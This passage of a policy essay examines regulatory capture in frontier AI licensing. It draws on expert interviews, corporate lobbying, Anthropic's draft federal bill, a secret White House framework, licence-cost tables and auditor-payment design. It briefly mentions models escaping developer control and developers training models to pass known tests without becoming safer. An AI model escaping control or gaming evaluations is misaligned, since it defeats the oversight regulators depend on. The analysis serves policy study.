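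The most direct study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), found the same emphasis. In January and February 2024, the researchers conducted 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities and civil society about what captured policy would look like and how companies were trying to get it. Most of the experts were American, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

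| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. One of those three dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers to entry because training runs cost a billion dollars anyway. Another expert suggested, more plausibly, that large companies might benefit by writing their existing practices into law, which would force competitors to match them at no extra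 cost to the large companies.

These counts record what experts believed, and 17 interviews from a non-random sample can't show how common a practice was. Influence on AI policy also looked different in early 2024, before any American government had tried to stop a frontier release. Still, most of the people best placed to notice a campaign for protective licensing didn't see one.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring that capture has already happened, partly because such accusations can be self-serving. The online essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes the tactic of alleging capture to defeat a rule that an industry dislikes.

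### Lobbying for rules and against them

People who argue that established firms support licensing to protect themselves usually cite Sam Altman's testimony to Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Altman said a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. OpenAI was then the clear leader, so licensing could well have protected it. Blumenthal and Senator Hawley proposed a licensing system four months later.

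This meets only part of the standard. A leading company asked for a rule that might have helped it, and two senators proposed something similar. But a company that sincerely feared its technology would have asked for the same thing, and Altman also told the senators not to slow down start-ups and open-source projects. Congress never passed a licensing law. By May 2025 Altman had reversed his position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI faced more competitors by then, so it would have had more reason to want a licence if it were looking for protection.

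AI companies often lobby on opposite sides. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter against premature limits on open-weight models (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to its own models. Each company's position suits its business, though this doesn't prove that either is insincere.

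After the restrictions of June 2026, executives who had supported deregulation began asking for formal rules (Constantin, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, 2026). Their requests are weak evidence of regulatory capture, because a start-up without contacts in the White House would want published rules even more.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for protective regulation in recent decades, and that a central AI regulator should also worry about other interests. Lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry have something to lose from AI. A medical association might, for example, press officials to refuse a licence to a model that gives good medical advice. This would turn a safety licence into protection for doctors, although it wouldn't be capture in Carpenter and Moss's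 sense, since doctors aren't the regulated industry. A statute that let officials refuse licences only for catastrophic risks would largely prevent this.

### Anthropic's influence on two bills

In 2024 Anthropic helped change SB 1047, a California AI bill. According to Ding's *Anthropic thinks benefits of California's AI bill may outweigh costs*, the bill's sponsor removed a planned government oversight board, relying partly on the company's input. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The company's efforts moved the text towards what it wanted. They may also have moved it away from the public interest, depending on how well the board would have worked. The governor vetoed the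 bill.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a more ambitious text, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared confidentially with congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

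Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department and examined developers periodically. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay the evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have had to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

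Hashim points out that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided every question without deferring to officials or evaluators. The court would have had to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

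Heron would probably have gone on sale under this bill. Its maker could have hired a cheap evaluator that missed the pathogen problem. Even if the evaluator had found it, officials would have had to prove that the danger was imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock nonetheless called the House draft of June 2026, an industry-friendly compromise, the best federal framework yet proposed, though he thought its override of state laws made it harmful as written.

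The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim says its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment are good.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had put ideas it had advocated for months into a draft bill because policymakers wanted to see them as legislative language. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the draft suggested Anthropic would accept a very weak compromise. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the bill's wording on state laws, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

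On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). A week later he conceded that the draft's override of state laws had been too broad and that the company should not have presented the draft as if it were a complete bill. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (*一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？*, 2026), he also promised to support mandatory testing, employee-like access for evaluators, and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum.

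The draft is good evidence that a safety-minded company will try to weaken the government's power over its own models. It isn't evidence of completed capture, because no policy changed and public criticism made the company retreat. It also doesn't fit Stigler's account, because cheap, self-certified evaluators would not have kept competitors out.

Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to want a strong role for the courts after the Commerce Department's unexplained restrictions in June. A court that owes officials no deference protects companies from political punishment, but it can also shield a dangerous model from restriction. Legislators could give developers a prompt hearing without making the government prove imminent catastrophe first.

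There may have been further influence that outsiders can't assess. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl headline, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bipartisan Senate negotiations on hold. The headline didn't specify what Anthropic objected to, so the company could have been resisting regulation or asking for more of it.

### A framework that only some companies saw

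The secret federal framework of August 2026 is better evidence of an advantage for established firms. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework to a select group of technology companies, while smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of the conversations. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes the result much as its title does.

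A company that knows which tests officials care about can prepare for them during training, while a start-up without that knowledge must guess or hire someone who has seen them. Even a voluntary framework with no fee can therefore raise a new firm's costs.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the White House AI framework. The signatories included Public Citizen, the Center for American Progress, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, groups that seldom agree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that national security might justify withholding some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements and operating details. It warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models.

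The letter said only "could", and nobody outside has shown that the companies changed the framework's content or that it serves them at the public's expense. Secrecy makes this impossible to check. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued in early September to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Hale reports the concern that secrecy might hide corruption (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The request doesn't prove corruption, but the public can't rule it out without the documents.

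Companies' behaviour suggests that official discretion already affects them. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) relays a Politico report that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in June because it might respond with export controls. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the process opaque and almost "vibes-based". Firms afraid to ask how a decision is made are unlikely to complain publicly when it goes wrong, so an absence of complaints is weak evidence that the process is fair.

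### What a licence costs a large firm and a small one

No public source gives a reliable cost for a frontier licence, because nobody has run a licensing scheme with published rules. As a rough comparison, the FDA charged about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 to review a new drug application with clinical data, though it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Companies also pay for their own trials, which cost far more.

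Suppose an AI licence costs a developer $10 million in testing, paperwork, lawyers and fees. The burden depends heavily on how much the developer spends on the model.

| Project | Training cost | Licence cost as a share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier run | $1 billion | 1% |
| Run of 10^26 operations at 2024 prices | $70 million | 14% |
| The same run at projected 2028 prices | $17.5 million | 57% |
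| Small firm fine-tuning an open-weight model | $1 million | 1,000% |

The two middle rows use Heim and Koessler's cost estimate and their figure for how fast computing prices fall. The other rows use round numbers. Security costs could change the result more than any fee, since protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service might cost far more than $10 million.

Critics of the entrenchment argument reply that few firms can train a frontier model anyway. The first row supports them. A firm that can raise $1 billion would probably not give up over another $10 million for a licence, and even a $50 million licence would add only 5%. Licensing is therefore unlikely to be what keeps a small start-up from competing at the frontier.

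The reply is much weaker if the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. A company with $20 million could then cross it and face a cost designed for firms fifty times larger. The reply also doesn't account for delay. A start-up with $60 million that spends $10 million a month would lose half its money in a three-month queue, while an established company could keep selling its previous model. Mid-sized firms may therefore benefit more from a quick decision than from a low fee.

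Legislators can reduce these costs with exemptions, but the choice of threshold matters. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop or needed a specified amount of computing power, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024). The House draft of June 2026 reserved its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that those developers would have needed audits twice a year. If audits and compliance staff cost $10 million a year, they would take up 2% of revenue for a firm just above that threshold and 0.1% for a firm with $10 billion in revenue.

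A revenue threshold spares small businesses but can also exempt a dangerous company that has little revenue. The start-up Safe Superintelligence had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. A threshold based on spending on AI development, as in the July version of FRONTIER, would cover such a company and still exempt firms that only adapt other people's models. Increasing obligations gradually would also avoid a sudden cost for a firm that grows just past the threshold.

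Open-weight developers face a different problem. Many of them aren't small, and Meta and Amazon could easily pay for a licence. But users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a sensible authority would test it without them, whereas a closed model can pass a test with its safeguards on. If Heron is dangerous only without its safeguards, its maker might get a licence to sell access but be refused one to publish the weights.

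Stricter rules for releasing weights than for selling access to a closed model would be justified, since nobody can recall published weights. They would still help companies that sell closed models, and start-ups that build on free weights would have fewer to choose from. An authority could limit this effect by blocking a release only when the model has a dangerous ability that no equally capable open model already offers. If a rival had published a model with the same ability months earlier, blocking the release would mainly protect that rival.

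### Whether fast growth leaves less room for capture

Gradual capability gains seem to give regulatory capture more time to develop. Officials and companies deal with each other for years, staff move between them, and the public loses interest if nothing goes wrong. Fast gains might leave too little time for this before the most important decisions.

A simple calculation supports part of the argument. If an authority starts out strict and becomes 5% less effective each year, it averts about 90% as much harm after two years as it did at first, but only about 60% as much after ten.

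How long a licence remains worthwhile also depends on how effective it is at the start. Under the invented costs used earlier, a licence had to avert at least 10% of the harm to be worthwhile. With gradual gains, the licence for models that might help with pathogens averted 52%, so it could lose 5% of its remaining effect each year for about 32 years before falling below that threshold. With fast continuous gains, the general licence averted only 12.6% and would fall below the threshold in about four and a half years at the same rate of loss. Fast growth leaves less time for capture to weaken a licence, but the licence may also start closer to the threshold.

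An authority's loss of strictness might depend on how many models it reviews rather than how many years pass. If it becomes 0.5% less strict with each review, it ends up about 5% less strict after a year with 10 reviews and 18% less strict after a year with 40. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that rapid innovation, an information gap between regulators and industry, and concentrated resources all make capture more likely. When only the developer understands a new ability, officials depend on that developer from the first day.

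The history so far fits both views. Boeing's relationship with the FAA developed over decades, but Anthropic helped change SB 1047 within a single legislative session. Gradual capability gains mainly give companies time to build influence over an existing regulator. Companies can influence a new law quickly, and they have the most to gain while legislators are still writing it.

### Whether each licence becomes more valuable

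The claim that fast growth makes each licence more valuable is better supported. If capability doubles every year, a company that waits three months for a licence falls about 16% behind its rivals. If capability doubles every three months, the same wait puts it 50% behind. When growth is faster, a company will therefore spend more to speed up its own review or slow down a rival's, and an official who controls the order of the queue can get more in return for favours.

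Licensing does not necessarily concentrate power, but it can if officials delay some developers longer than others, especially when capability grows quickly. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If both wait a month for approval, the lead is still three months. If officials approve the leader at once and hold the rival for three months, the lead becomes six months. If capability doubles every three months, the leader's advantage then grows from twofold to fourfold. If capability doubles every year, the advantage grows only from 1.19 times to 1.41 times.

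But an equal delay can shift power from the public to the companies. Under a release licence, Heron's maker could use Heron internally throughout the review while customers and independent researchers had no access to it. If the company used that time to build a better successor, the public would always be a generation behind. Stix and colleagues' fear that a company could gain political power through internal progress is therefore a reason to license internal use as well as release.

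Officials also gain power, because they see the strongest models first and, under the June 2026 order, can help choose which partners get early access. A government that used this position to give its allies months of exclusive use would concentrate power even if every model were safe.

The danger of favouritism is probably greatest after a capability jump. Regulators may make only one decision about one model, so slow erosion hardly matters, but that decision could give the winner a very large lead. The evidence would also be thin, so a biased refusal would look much like a cautious one. A biased approval would also be hard to detect, because officials under pressure to favour the company could truthfully say that no test had proved the model dangerous.

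### Matching safeguards to the problem

Published criteria are the best general safeguard, since they help small applicants prepare and make unequal treatment easier to spot. However, a developer can train its model to pass a known test without making it safer. An authority can largely prevent this by publishing the standard and the kinds of test it uses while keeping the questions secret, as examination boards do.

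Appeals work best against political punishment. They do little about lax approvals if only the applicant can appeal, because a company will challenge a refusal but never an approval it shouldn't have received. Over time, this gives officials a reason to approve doubtful models. A law could correct the imbalance by letting a state attorney general or a qualified outside expert demand a review of an approval, with strict limits to stop rivals from using the process to cause delay.

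Giving independent researchers access is the strongest protection against lax regulation. They could repeat a sample of tests and publish the results, with dangerous details removed. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for private auditors and tougher rules on officials who move to industry, but they also note that government needs people with industry expertise. A complete ban on such moves could leave a regulator with nobody who understands Heron.

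How auditors get paid matters as much as who they are. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in a 2013 study of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their emissions. The gain might be smaller in AI, because pollution is easier to measure than a model's ability to help a novice with a pathogen. But the experiment is a good reason to reject the payment arrangement in Anthropic's draft and have the authority assign the evaluators and pay them with money it collects from developers.

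Safeguards also have to fit the time available:

| Problem | Gradual gains | Fast continuous gains | Capability jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Fee waivers and a regularly updated spending threshold | The same deadlines for every applicant and help for small ones | Equal conditions for any rival that reaches the same ability |
| Laxity | Outside retests, staff rotation and regular public reviews | Randomly assigned evaluators and prompt publication of approvals | A second opinion from evaluators the company did not choose |
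| Political favour | Published criteria and ordinary court review | Written reasons and an appeal that takes days | Written reasons, and orders that lapse unless officials defend them |

Public consultation is useful in the first column but may be too slow for the others. Wei and colleagues themselves warn that wider participation can slow policy down. Under fast growth, officials could consult on the criteria beforehand and publish their reasons after each decision, which would add almost no time to the review. After a jump, they might have to keep some of those reasons secret to avoid helping attackers. They could still show the full reasons to a judge and a few cleared experts from outside the government and the company, none of whom saw the evidence against Fable 5 in June.
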